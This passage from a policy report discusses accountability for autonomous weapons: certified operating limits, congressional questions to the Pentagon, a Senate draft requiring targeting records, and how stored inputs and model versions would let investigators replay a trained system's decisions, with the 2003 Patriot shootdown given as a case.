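Written limits can make accountability fairer. If the developer certifies a seeker for desert in summer and a commander uses it in snow, the commander is responsible for that choice. If it fails in the desert far more often than the tests indicated, investigators should look first at the developer and the testers. Senator Ruben Gallego has also raised prevention, asking the Pentagon in a letter whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on such weapons, has its own staff for reducing civilian harm during development and testing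 (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new directive would guard against the risks, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026).

Investigators need records whether a system's rules were written by hand or learned in training. The Senate draft would require weapons to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target. For a trained model, the "logic" would be a file of millions of weights, which nobody can read as an explanation. But if the weapon stores the images and the exact version of the model, investigators can rerun the calculation, then remove a road or alter a shadow in the image and see which changes affect the result. Investigators of the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 lacked such records and could not replay the error, even though engineers had written Patriot's rules by hand.
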